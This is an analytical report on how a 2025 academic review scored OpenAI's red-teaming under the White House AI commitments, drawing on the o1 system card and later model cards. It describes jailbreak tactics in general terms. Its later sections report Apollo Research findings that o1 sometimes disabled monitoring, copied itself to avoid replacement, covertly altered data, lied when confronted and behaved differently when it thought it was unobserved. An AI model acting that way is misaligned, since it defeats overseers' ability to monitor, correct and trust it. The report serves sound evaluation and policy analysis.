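# OpenAI's red-teaming score in the 2025 Stanford review of the White House AI commitments

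## The promise OpenAI made and how the review scored it

OpenAI scored three out of three points for red-teaming in a 2025 academic review of the voluntary promises AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 on. Red-teaming means testing an AI model by trying to make it behave harmfully or reveal dangerous abilities. Across all the promises, OpenAI earned 25 of 30 points (83.3%), the highest score of the 16 companies reviewed. The five points it missed were for running an insider threat detection programme, reporting its model's limitations, reporting the uses its model is suited to, empowering trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand the technology.

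Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the promises with what the companies had published about their own conduct. Jennifer Wang was at Brown University, Kayla Huang at Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani at Stanford. The average company got 53% of the points. The abstract published with the conference proceedings in October 2025 gives the average as 52%, but OpenAI's score is the same in both versions. Readers may also see a figure of 85% for OpenAI, which is the mean of its percentages on the eight commitments, so a commitment with two questions counts as much as one with seven.

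"Red-teaming" takes its name from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Someone red-teaming an AI model might ask it for help with a weapon and, when it refuses, present the request as fiction or split it into harmless-looking pieces, noting which attempts succeed. Some red-teaming tests what a model is able to do, such as whether it can find a security hole in real software when given the right tools. A company's own staff can do the work (internal red-teaming), or the company can bring in outside experts or organisations (external red-teaming). Outsiders have less of a stake in the launch date, and they often know things the company does not. For example, it takes a biologist to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would really help anyone.

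### The promise of July 2023

The Biden administration announced the eight commitments on 21 July 2023. OpenAI signed them alongside Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. The first commitment is on red-teaming. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits the companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security. OpenAI reprinted the full list that month in its own post, *Moving AI governance forward*.

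The companies also promised to develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", to draw on independent experts for it, and to apply it to "all major public releases of new models within scope". In designing the regime they would give "significant attention" to five areas of risk:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a system making a weapon easier to design or acquire
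- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding or exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of a model interacting with other systems and using tools, including any capacity to control physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate"
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Most of the seven companies already red-teamed their models in-house, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, but they had never before all agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release. The companies did not specify how much testing would be enough. The Associated Press pointed out the same day, in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), that the commitments also gave no detail on who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account.

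The companies committed to disclosing their red-teaming and safety procedures in the public reports they would publish on new models. The review relies on public evidence, and Wang and colleagues concede that companies promised to publish such evidence only under the sixth commitment, which covers public reporting. They seem to concede slightly too much, because the red-teaming commitment in the White House text also includes a disclosure promise, though it points to the same reports. On red-teaming, at least, searching for public evidence holds companies to something they agreed to.

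The words "within scope" limit the promise to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, and DALL-E 2 for images. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this explicit focus on frontier models notable. A weaker model falls outside the promise, however many people use it. It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023, which would cover every later OpenAI model stronger than GPT-4, or the day of each release, which would cover only models stronger than everything then on the market.

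Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and the White House changed the wording. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) sets the threshold at each signatory's own best model instead of the industry's. The old threshold would probably have required very little of the new signatories, since few of them were building rivals to GPT-4. The White House also softened the list of risks, so that companies had to attend to them "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It did not state whether the new wording replaced the old for the companies that had signed in July.

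The change of scope makes OpenAI's promise clearer and, if anything, wider, because any model that surpasses OpenAI's previous best now counts, even if a competitor has a stronger one. The softened list would have made the promise easier to keep, because OpenAI could have skipped a risk it considered irrelevant to a given model. Wang and colleagues quote the list without that qualifier, so they held OpenAI to the stricter July text, which is the one OpenAI signed.

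### From promise to points

The commitments contain no test for whether a company has met them, so Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point and based on a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. Three indicators came from the red-teaming commitment: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and whether the red-teaming covered every listed risk (the coverage indicator). They gave no half points, to keep subjective judgement to a minimum, and they admit that yes-or-no scoring may throw away useful information.

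The reviewers counted only what the companies themselves had deliberately disclosed, not leaks, press reports or outside analyses. They thought this fairer because each company then controls its own score through what it chooses to publish. They first collected each company's main documents, such as blog posts, technical reports, safety policies and system cards (company reports on a model's safety tests and their results). Then, for each company and indicator, they used a standard query to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit, and checked the pages it returned. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, so nothing OpenAI released or published after that affects its score.

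For indicators that concerned a particular model, the authors looked at one flagship model per company, the one they judged most salient or most capable. For OpenAI they picked o1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. This is a narrow sample, because OpenAI's promise covers every major release within scope. The authors acknowledge that other models may also fall under the commitments.

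Two of the authors then independently scored all 16 companies on all 30 indicators, backing each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and all the authors discussed the other 117 until they reached agreement. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial, which seems a little generous for yes-or-no questions. Companies received points about half the time, so two people guessing at random would agree on roughly half the scores. The scorers' agreement was about halfway between that and a perfect match. The authors attribute much of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in company documents. They don't report a separate agreement rate for red-teaming.

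They also refined their criteria as disagreements came up during scoring. Under the final red-teaming criteria, a company must distinguish its internal red-teaming from its external red-teaming to earn the internal point, and the internal work must cover at least misuse, societal risks and national security concerns. For the external point, it must have run a structured, organised exercise focused solely on external red-teaming, and it must describe the external team's role and activities and again distinguish internal from external work. A bug bounty, which is a standing reward for outsiders who report flaws, does not qualify. For the coverage indicator, the company's red-teaming must cover all the risk areas on the White House list.

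That last criterion gives nothing to a company that tested for only four of the five risks. It is much less strict about how thorough the testing was, because the companies had promised "significant attention" to each risk and the criterion sets no minimum number of testers, hours or attempts for any of them.

A zero in the review means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence to award the point. They accept that a company may be keeping a commitment without publishing proof. OpenAI got a zero on insider threats because the authors found no evidence, and another on limitations because they judged that the safety challenges discussed in o1's system card fell short of a comprehensive description. Some companies that publicly reported red-teaming also got a zero for it because they gave too little detail to meet the criteria. Where OpenAI got a point, its documents satisfied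 the authors, who did not watch or repeat any of the tests.

### Whether the promise still stands

The commitments have no expiry date, but the companies said they intended them to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Bruce Reed, then White House deputy chief of staff, described them to reporters as "a bridge to where we need to go", KTVZ reported. President Biden's executive order on AI was later revoked, but Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments were not revoked with it. It remains an open question whether regulations that would replace the commitments have come into force.

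California partly requires this kind of disclosure under SB 53, a law it enacted in September 2025. The strictest requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may publish these summaries in a system card.

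None of this requires developers to red-team their models. The disclosure about outside evaluators applies only "if any" were involved, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). In November 2026, California still required no audits of developers and set no standard that a model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The law is also narrower than the White House list. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. That definition excludes bias and discrimination, the last item on the White House list. New York and Illinois have since adopted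 similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The paper describes the Californian approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it.

The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing itself. Article 55 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most capable ones) to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, which is close to red-teaming. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according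 to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's Henna Virkkunen listed external evaluation among the subjects of the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, in remarks quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents that prompted the requests.

OpenAI now has a legal duty in Europe that overlaps heavily with its red-teaming promise, and a duty in California to publish some of the results. Whether these duties cover "substantially the same issues" is a matter of judgement, and the White House didn't name anyone to decide. Because the promise was American, the phrase presumably refers to future American law, and the American state laws leave both the red-teaming and the choice of outside testers largely to the companies. If so, OpenAI's promise probably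 still stands in December 2026, though no one can enforce it.

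## The points for internal and external red-teaming

Wang and colleagues cited o1's system card for the internal red-teaming point. For the external red-teaming point, they cited OpenAI's announcement of a network of outside testers, which came out more than a year before o1. Both points are defensible, although neither document is quite the evidence the criteria require.

### Internal red-teaming

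Wang and colleagues justify the point for internal red-teaming in one sentence. They credit OpenAI with reporting this work in the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) and with covering the three areas their criterion requires: misuse, societal risks and national security. OpenAI published the card on 5 December 2024.

In the card's introduction, OpenAI lists its safety work on o1 as "safety evaluations, external red teaming, and Preparedness Framework evaluations". (The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for testing models for catastrophic risks and deciding whether to release them.) Internal red-teaming is not on the list, and no section of the card describes any work under that name. OpenAI contrasts its outside testers' work with "the internal evaluations performed above". The words "Internal Red Teaming" appear only in the credits at the end, above the names of four staff members.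 OpenAI does not say what the four did, how long they spent or what they found.

The point therefore depends on whether the internal evaluations count as red-teaming. In many of them, OpenAI did try to make the model misbehave. It gave o1 requests that the model should refuse, such as those for hateful content or criminal advice. On the harder of the two sets, o1 avoided unsafe answers 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI also tried four collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, taken from real ChatGPT use, publicly known attacks, human red-teamers and an academic benchmark called StrongReject. On StrongReject, which OpenAI scored using only the most effective tenth of the attacks on each prompt, o1 got 0.72 out of 1 and GPT-4o got 0.22. In another test, OpenAI told the model to act as a maths tutor without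 revealing the answer, then tried to trick it into doing so. When the instruction had the highest level of authority, o1 withheld the answer 95% of the time, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

These tests cover misuse well. For national security, the card describes many hacking and weapons tests under the Preparedness Framework, though outside experts took part in some of them. The evidence on societal risks is thinner. Some of the forbidden requests involved hate and harassment, but OpenAI's main tests for bias used questions that invite stereotyped answers and imaginary decisions, such as who should get priority for a kidney transplant. In the decisions, OpenAI varied the person's age, race and gender. Tests like these measure how biased a model is in ordinary use, with little deliberate effort to provoke bias.

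OpenAI has used the term both broadly and narrowly. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement of the tester network, OpenAI noted that people had applied "red teaming" to many methods, including "stress testing of mitigations", meaning tests of a model's safeguards. The jailbreak tests fit that description. In the o1 card, however, OpenAI describes red-teaming as experts carrying out "open-ended discovery for possible risks". The jailbreak tests don't fit this narrower description, because they run a fixed collection of known jailbreaks and use software to grade the answers. They can show that a model resists known attacks but are unlikely to reveal new ones.

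The criterion also requires a company to distinguish its internal red-teaming from its external red-teaming. The reviewers refused Stability AI the internal point because it had not done so. OpenAI describes its own tests and those of outsiders in separate sections, but it doesn't call its own tests red-teaming. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the difference in wording and presumably looked at what the tests did. That is a fair reading on a broad definition of red-teaming, and OpenAI earned the point. But there is little evidence, beyond four names, that OpenAI's staff searched for new ways to break o1.

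### The Red Teaming Network

The reviewers gave OpenAI the external point for launching its Red Teaming Network, which they describe as a community of experts that informs the company's risk assessments. OpenAI announced the network on 19 September 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI seeks diverse group of domain experts* (2023), about two months after making its promise to the White House. The company had already brought in outside experts to test its image generator DALL-E 2 in early 2022, and later GPT-4. With the network, it wanted a standing group of testers so that it would not have to find new ones before each major launch.

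Anyone with relevant expertise could apply until 1 December 2023. OpenAI's announcement listed 26 fields of interest, from chemistry, biology and cybersecurity to law, child safety and linguistics. Applicants did not need technical skills or experience with AI. OpenAI looked for demonstrated expertise, an interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also gave weight to diverse backgrounds, a spread of countries and fluency in more than one language. OpenAI itself selected the members and would choose which of them to invite to each project.

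Members might test a new model, or one area of risk on a model already in public use. OpenAI would pay them for their time on a project. The commitment could be as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI warned members not to expect to test every new model. They would work under non-disclosure agreements, and some of the work might stay confidential indefinitely, though OpenAI said it had published many earlier findings in system cards and blog posts. Between projects, members could discuss red-teaming methods and findings with one another.

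OpenAI had promised a detailed red-teaming regime that drew on independent experts. The announcement is good evidence for the experts but weaker evidence for a detailed regime, because it is essentially a recruitment notice, and a company could publish one and then hardly use the people it recruited. The reviewers' criterion requires a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming and a description of what the external team does. The announcement describes the members' role in general terms, but it could not report an exercise the network had carried out, because OpenAI was still looking for members.

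OpenAI was fairly careful about what it claimed for the network. It called the network "a complement to externally specified governance practices, such as third party audits", and wrote that it was working towards clearer terminology than "red teaming", partly to avoid giving "false assurances".

OpenAI had published more suitable evidence by the review's cut-off date. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), posted on 21 November, introduced two papers on its external and automated red-teaming. The review's references include neither the post nor the papers. The o1 card, which the reviewers used for other points, has a section on external red-teaming with dates, methods and results. The reviewers raised no doubts about the announcement, and the mismatch is apparent only when it is compared with their criterion. The mismatch affects the citation more than the score, because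 OpenAI comfortably meets the criterion with the o1 card's section as evidence.

### How outsiders tested o1

The card names 45 individuals and six organisations as red-teamers. The organisations were Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR and Virtue AI. OpenAI reports separate results for Apollo Research, Gray Swan and METR. The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release, but OpenAI left their results out of the card. The card says that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans to release the model.

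Red-teamers had access to o1 for up to about two months before its launch, from October to early December 2024. An earlier round ran from early August to mid-September, presumably on o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models in the series. Testers used snapshots of the model saved at different stages of training, some with more safety training than others. The dates do not show how much testing took place, and OpenAI gives no total of hours or attempts.

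External red-teamers tested a "near-final" snapshot of o1, while OpenAI ran its own safety evaluations on the release version, according to a section that OpenAI (2024) added to the web version of the system card on 19 December, two weeks after the launch. Both versions had the same base model, and the later training had made o1 better at following instructions and formats. OpenAI decided that the earlier results still applied.

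Some gap of this kind is hard to avoid, because a company that wants to act on what testers find has to give them the model before it is finished. OpenAI's reasoning is also plausible, but the card's hacking results are a reason for caution. On the university-level challenges, o1-preview solved 25% and o1 only 13%, which OpenAI attributes largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. If instruction-following can affect a test of dangerous abilities that much, improving it after the red-teaming might matter too.

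#### The comparison with GPT-4o

Members of the Red Teaming Network blindly compared o1 and GPT-4o in conversations where both models answered side by side. Testers chose their own topics and lines of attack, then judged which model was less safe. OpenAI counted only conversations in which the tester saw at least one unsafe answer. Of these, testers rated o1 safer in 59.75% and GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, and called the remaining 11.76% a tie. Excluding ties, o1 was rated safer about two times in three. OpenAI also reports an effect size (Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions) of 0.319, which is conventionally considered between small and medium.

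OpenAI left out every conversation in which both models behaved well, so these percentages compare how the models fail and do not show how often either is unsafe. OpenAI acknowledges that the ratings were subjective, and it does not report how many testers or conversations they came from, so readers cannot calculate the margin of error.

The testers' criticisms of o1 are at least as informative. When they asked for dangerous or illicit advice, o1 tended to give more detail than GPT-4o. It also engaged more deeply with risky activities. For example, when asked how to attach a rope for rock climbing, GPT-4o would stay general, while o1 gave specifics that a climber might rely on too much. Some of o1's refusals were curt and left out explanations or sources of help that testers valued. On some health questions, o1 followed a policy OpenAI had trained into it and withheld relevant information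 about personal traits, and testers thought this made the answer less safe. A fixed set of prompts would probably have missed many of these problems.

#### The Gray Swan arena

OpenAI also made o1 available in an online arena run by the company Gray Swan, where participants try to jailbreak AI models. The challenge covered violent content, self-harm content and malicious code. This table gives the share of submitted attempts that succeeded against each model.

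| Type of attempt | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful text | 6% | about 3.5% |
| Harmful content from text and images | 5% | about 4% |
| Malicious code | 5% | about 6% |

On violence and self-harm, o1 did slightly worse than the older model. An attempt in these areas counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation software gave the answer a score of at least 0.8, while Gray Swan's software judged the code. OpenAI reviewed the data and concluded that o1 wrote longer and more detailed answers once someone had got past its refusals, so more of them reached the threshold. This matches what the network's members noticed. The explanation is only partly reassuring, because a more detailed harmful answer is usually more useful.

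The arena results also bear on the internal point. In OpenAI's own tests with known jailbreaks, o1 was far more robust than GPT-4o. In the arena, where people could try whatever they liked, that advantage disappeared in two of the three categories. The contrast may be partly due to differences in method, since the grading differed and OpenAI does not report how many attempts people made or whether the same people attacked both models. Still, it illustrates well why the White House asked for external as well as internal red-teaming. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing a result in which its new model looked worse than its old one.

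Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI a further point under the separate commitment on public reporting, for disclosing the results of adversarial testing, and cited the card's external red-teaming as the reason. The commitment refers to testing done "to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment", and the card is less clear on this point. OpenAI's rule for releasing a model depends on the model's risk ratings under the Preparedness Framework. The card does not specify a success rate in the arena, or a result in the blind comparison, that would have delayed the launch.

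### "All major public releases"

OpenAI promised external red-teaming for "all major public releases of new models within scope". The reviewers quote these words as the basis for the external indicator, but their criterion does not require evidence about more than one release. This limit of the method applies to all 16 companies. To check whether a company kept the promise for every release it covers, a reviewer would have to list the company's releases since it signed, decide which were major and within scope, and look for evidence of outside testing for each.

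The two documents behind OpenAI's points provide only limited evidence of its red-teaming. The announcement does not commit the network to testing every model. The card covers o1 and o1-mini, and refers readers to an earlier card, published on 12 September 2024, for o1-preview. The later card includes GPT-4o only for comparison with o1, so OpenAI's full marks don't show how thoroughly it tested GPT-4o before release.

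OpenAI launched an improved version of o1 on 17 December 2024 and stated in a footnote to the web card that the card's contents did not apply to it. The review's cut-off date was two weeks later, so the card it credited did not cover every public version of o1. OpenAI described such updates as "small improvements", and most people would probably not call this one a major release of a new model. But the commitments do not define "major", and the White House's wording from September 2023 covers any model more powerful than the company's previous best. A company that updates its models constantly could end up with one very different from the version outsiders tested, without ever making a release that it considers major.

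Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks so that each company would control its own score. This is reasonable because newspapers cover OpenAI far more than Cohere or Salesforce, and counting their stories would penalise the companies that get the most coverage. Claims from anonymous employees are also hard to check. But journalists can sometimes find out how much time a company gave its testers, and even a well-founded report of rushed testing could not have lowered OpenAI's score. An admission from OpenAI itself might not have lowered it either, because the criteria set no minimum length for red-teaming. On the vaguest commitments, such as protecting children, the reviewers gave companies credit for helpful steps even when other conduct contradicted them.

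The reviewers' exclusion of leaks matters more for external red-teaming because members of OpenAI's red-teaming network work under non-disclosure agreements. If a member thought OpenAI had allowed too little time or ignored a finding, the public would probably learn of it only through OpenAI or a leak. The closest thing to an outside check that the reviewers discuss is Melissa Heikkilä's article in *MIT Technology Review*, published on the first anniversary of the commitments. She asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. She found evidence that companies had taken technical steps such as red-teaming, which largely agrees with the review. However, her evidence also came mainly from the companies' own accounts.

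## The point for covering every listed risk

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the coverage point. Wang and colleagues credit both with red-teaming that addresses every risk area in the commitment. For OpenAI, they cite o1's system card, where they find "full coverage" of the listed risks under external red-teaming.

The card's section on external red-teaming does not quite support that. It lists four subjects: deceptive alignment (a model hiding goals that differ from its developer's), AI research and development, cybersecurity, and violations of OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI also tested for weapons and bias, but it reports those tests elsewhere in the card. This table shows who tested what across the whole card.

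| Listed risk | What outsiders did | What OpenAI's staff did | Sections of the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological | Experts probed o1 for help with weapons and rated the danger | Ran question sets and simple lab-related tasks | 4.5, 4.6 |
| Cyber | Red-teamers covered cybersecurity; Gray Swan's participants sought malicious code | Set o1 more than a hundred hacking challenges | 3.4, 4.4 |
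| System interaction and tool use | Apollo Research and METR gave o1 tools and tasks to carry out alone | Tested o1 in a terminal and a web browser | 3.4, 4.5, 4.8 |
| Self-replication | Apollo Research tested whether o1 would try to copy itself | Tested steps a model would need to run copies of itself | 3.4, 4.8 |
| Societal risks such as bias | No test aimed at bias | Ran bias benchmarks and persuasion tests | 3.1, 4.7 |

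### Weapons and hacking

Outside experts did much of the weapons testing, although OpenAI presents it as part of its Preparedness Framework evaluations. Biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, an organisation that does national security work in the life sciences, designed scenarios to test whether o1 could help someone create a new chemical or biological weapon. They used a version without safety training so that refusals would not hide the information it could provide. Of the 34 scenarios, 22 were rated Medium risk and 12 Low. The experts found that o1 was good at pulling together published research on such threats but added little to existing resources for designing a new one that would work.

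For radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI recruited nine specialists with experience in industry and government. It trained them on its risk thresholds and tested them with a 20-question quiz. They held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that also lacked safety training. They initially rated four conversations High, but other experts reviewed these and lowered the ratings, leaving 32 at Low and ten at Medium. The version with safety training refused all the prompts that had led to Medium or High ratings. OpenAI used no classified information, and it concedes that a comprehensive evaluation of nuclear risks would require working with the US Department of Energy.

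OpenAI also measured how useful o1's biology answers were. In one test, 46 biology experts compared them with some of the best answers that human experts had written with internet access. A version of o1 without safety training won 75% of the comparisons on accuracy and 80% on how easy the procedure would be to carry out in a lab. OpenAI rated o1's chemical and biological risk Medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It judged that non-experts would still lack the necessary laboratory skills.

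The exercises with Signature Science and the nuclear specialists were effectively red-teaming, since experts were deliberately looking for dangerous abilities. OpenAI is inconsistent about using the term for this work. It does not list Signature Science among the six red-teaming organisations in the acknowledgements, but in the card's conclusion it says that "collaborations with external red teamers", alongside its internal evaluations, helped identify the Medium weapons risk. The reviewers therefore had good reason to count this work, even though it falls outside the section they cited.

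The card's only separate outside results on hacking are Gray Swan's on malicious code. OpenAI's staff did most of the testing that the card describes in detail. They used "capture the flag" challenges, where a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. With 12 attempts at each challenge and up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt, o1 solved 46% of the school-level challenges and 13% of the professional ones. OpenAI rated the risk Low. It warns that all its Preparedness results are a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might reveal abilities that its tests missed.

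### Tool use and self-replication

Apollo Research and METR provide the card's best outside evidence on these two risks. Apollo studies whether AI systems might scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers or users do not share. In its tests, o1 worked alone on a computer where it could run commands. Apollo gave o1 a goal, strongly instructed it to pursue that goal, and then let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else. o1 could correct course, openly pursue its own goal, or scheme.

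In Apollo's tests, o1 sometimes schemed. When it had evidence that acting on its goal would lead to a shutdown, it tried to disable the monitoring in 5% of cases. When it found memos describing a plan to replace it with a new model, it tried to copy itself over the replacement in 2% of cases, which bears directly on self-replication. It also secretly altered data it was processing to serve its own goal in 19% of cases. GPT-4o did none of these things. When Apollo confronted o1 about its actions, o1 denied them or made up an explanation in 99% of cases.

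Apollo designed the scenarios to make scheming the best strategy, so these rates do not measure how often o1 would scheme in ordinary use. When Apollo gave o1 a goal without telling it to pursue the goal strongly, o1 tried to disable oversight in under 1% of cases and altered data in 6%. Apollo thought o1 was probably too weak at acting on its own to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but did not directly test this. Apollo also had no access to o1's full reasoning and relied on short summaries that it prompted the model to write.

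METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, a version saved before training was complete. It gave the model multi-step tasks in virtual computer environments. The results depended heavily on the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task. With simple scaffolding, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. After METR adapted the scaffolding, partly by having o1 choose among six options at each step, the model performed about as well as people who had two hours per task.

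METR did not think this was a good estimate of the most o1 could do. It judged that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where o1 misused its tools, and it lacked information about the tool formats OpenAI had used in training. METR's work covers tool use, but it may understate the abilities of the model OpenAI released.

OpenAI's staff tested some of the steps a model would need to take to survive and spread on its own. The tasks included renting a powerful computer and setting up another AI model on a server. o1 failed all the main tasks. OpenAI's automatic grader occasionally passed o1 or a related model, but staff who read the attempts found major parts missing. They rated the risk from o1's autonomy Low.

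The White House's item on tool use also includes the capacity to control physical systems. The main part of the card describes no test in which o1 operated physical equipment. In the closest tests, OpenAI had o1 try to order DNA online, which it failed to do, and Apollo had o1 act as a city's traffic manager in a simulation. The reviewers' criterion applies to each risk area as a whole, so OpenAI probably does not lose the point for this omission.

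The tests by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes do not help fill any row of the table, because the card does not describe what they covered or found. A report from the institutes could not have changed the score either, because the reviewers excluded outside analyses.

### Bias

The evidence is weakest on societal risks. On BBQ, a published set of stereotype questions that OpenAI's staff used, o1 answered 93% correctly when the question had a clear answer, compared with 72% for GPT-4o. When there was not enough information to answer, o1 correctly said so 96% of the time and GPT-4o 97%. In the hypothetical decisions, o1 was less biased than GPT-4o when a person's age, race or gender was only implied, but more biased when it was stated.

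A red-teamer would try harder to provoke bias, perhaps spending an hour trying to make o1 justify rejecting a job applicant because of her religion and changing tactics each time it resisted. The card does not describe staff or outsiders doing anything like this. Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network could raise any subject, so some of them may have tried. But OpenAI does not mention bias among the common problems it found in conversations where testers judged o1 less safe than GPT-4o. The acknowledgements name the outside testers but not their fields or tasks, and OpenAI does not describe what three of the six organisations tested.

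OpenAI's case is stronger if societal risks include manipulation. Persuasion was one of the four risk categories in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI rated o1 Medium on it. Staff had o1 write replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Human raters scored the arguments, and a reply from o1 had roughly an 80–90% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human reply. In another test, o1 played a con artist and got GPT-4o to hand over money in 27% of 1,000 conversations. Instructing a model to manipulate someone is close to red-teaming. But the White House's only examples of societal risks are bias and discrimination, and the persuasion tests address neither.

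OpenAI divided the testing in much the same way for its deep research tool. According to the *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025), outside red-teamers focused on privacy, disallowed content and several kinds of risky advice, while OpenAI tested for bias separately, again using BBQ. This suggests that OpenAI treated bias mainly as something to measure with a benchmark, and that the gap in o1's card was not a one-off oversight.

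### Whether OpenAI earned the point

The reviewers' decision can reasonably be defended. Their coverage criterion is about a company's "red-teaming efforts", which can include internal work, and under the White House text companies should give attention to the five risks across their whole red-teaming regime. The reviewers also gave OpenAI the point for internal red-teaming based on tests that the company mostly called evaluations. If those tests count as red-teaming, it would be consistent to count the bias tests too, in which case OpenAI has covered all five risks.

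But this reading would count almost any safety test as red-teaming. Every company that ran BBQ and published its score would have covered bias. Wang and colleagues award separate points for reporting safety evaluations and for reporting on societal risks, which suggests that they distinguish evaluating a model from red-teaming it. OpenAI earned both points.

On balance, the card shows red-teaming of four risks and ordinary testing of the fifth. The point is defensible if the criterion is read generously, but not for the reason the reviewers gave, because the external red-teaming section alone does not show coverage of all five risks. Wang and colleagues did not record this gap.

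Without the coverage point, OpenAI would have two of three points for red-teaming (66.7%), the same as Google, Meta and Nvidia, and Anthropic would be the only company with full marks. OpenAI's overall score would fall from 25 to 24 of 30 (80.0%), equal to Anthropic's published total. OpenAI's average across the eight commitments would drop from 85% to about 81%, still above Anthropic's 77%.

Anthropic's total also includes a coverage point, however, so it would be unfair to recheck only OpenAI. If both companies lost the point, OpenAI would still lead by 24 points to 23. The disputed point matters much more to OpenAI's full marks for red-teaming than to its first place in the ranking.

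### Coverage in OpenAI's newest system card

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and describes it as its "new frontier model" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's safety testing categories have changed since o1. According to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. It no longer tracks radiological and nuclear risks, persuasion or general autonomy as categories, although it may still test for them in other ways.

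The new model is also far more dangerous than o1 by OpenAI's ratings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI judged that the model meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold in the other two categories. OpenAI had rated o1 Low on cybersecurity two years earlier.

Outside testing for biological risks led directly to a change before the release. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received access on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its tests asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated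 version that refused every request. Versions with all the safeguards for public use had refused throughout.

Other outsiders contributed to the biological testing. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a Sequitur Research test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. The test is also relevant to tool use, though working in a simulation falls short of controlling real equipment.

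On cyber risks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model with its cyber safeguards disabled. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network in which the testers had not deliberately built a way in for attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests on this network, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI published this work two weeks after the model's release.

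AISI also looked for misaligned behaviour, and the GPT-6.2 card has a separate section on its findings. For the previous flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists outside alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research. It also reports that Gray Swan tested that model against malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Outside testing of how OpenAI's models behave when they act on their own has therefore continued since o1.

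Such testing is becoming harder to interpret. Mowshowitz notes from the card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Apollo had already seen a related problem with o1. In 37% of scenarios, the model followed its developers' goals when it believed it was being evaluated and switched to its own when it believed there was little oversight.
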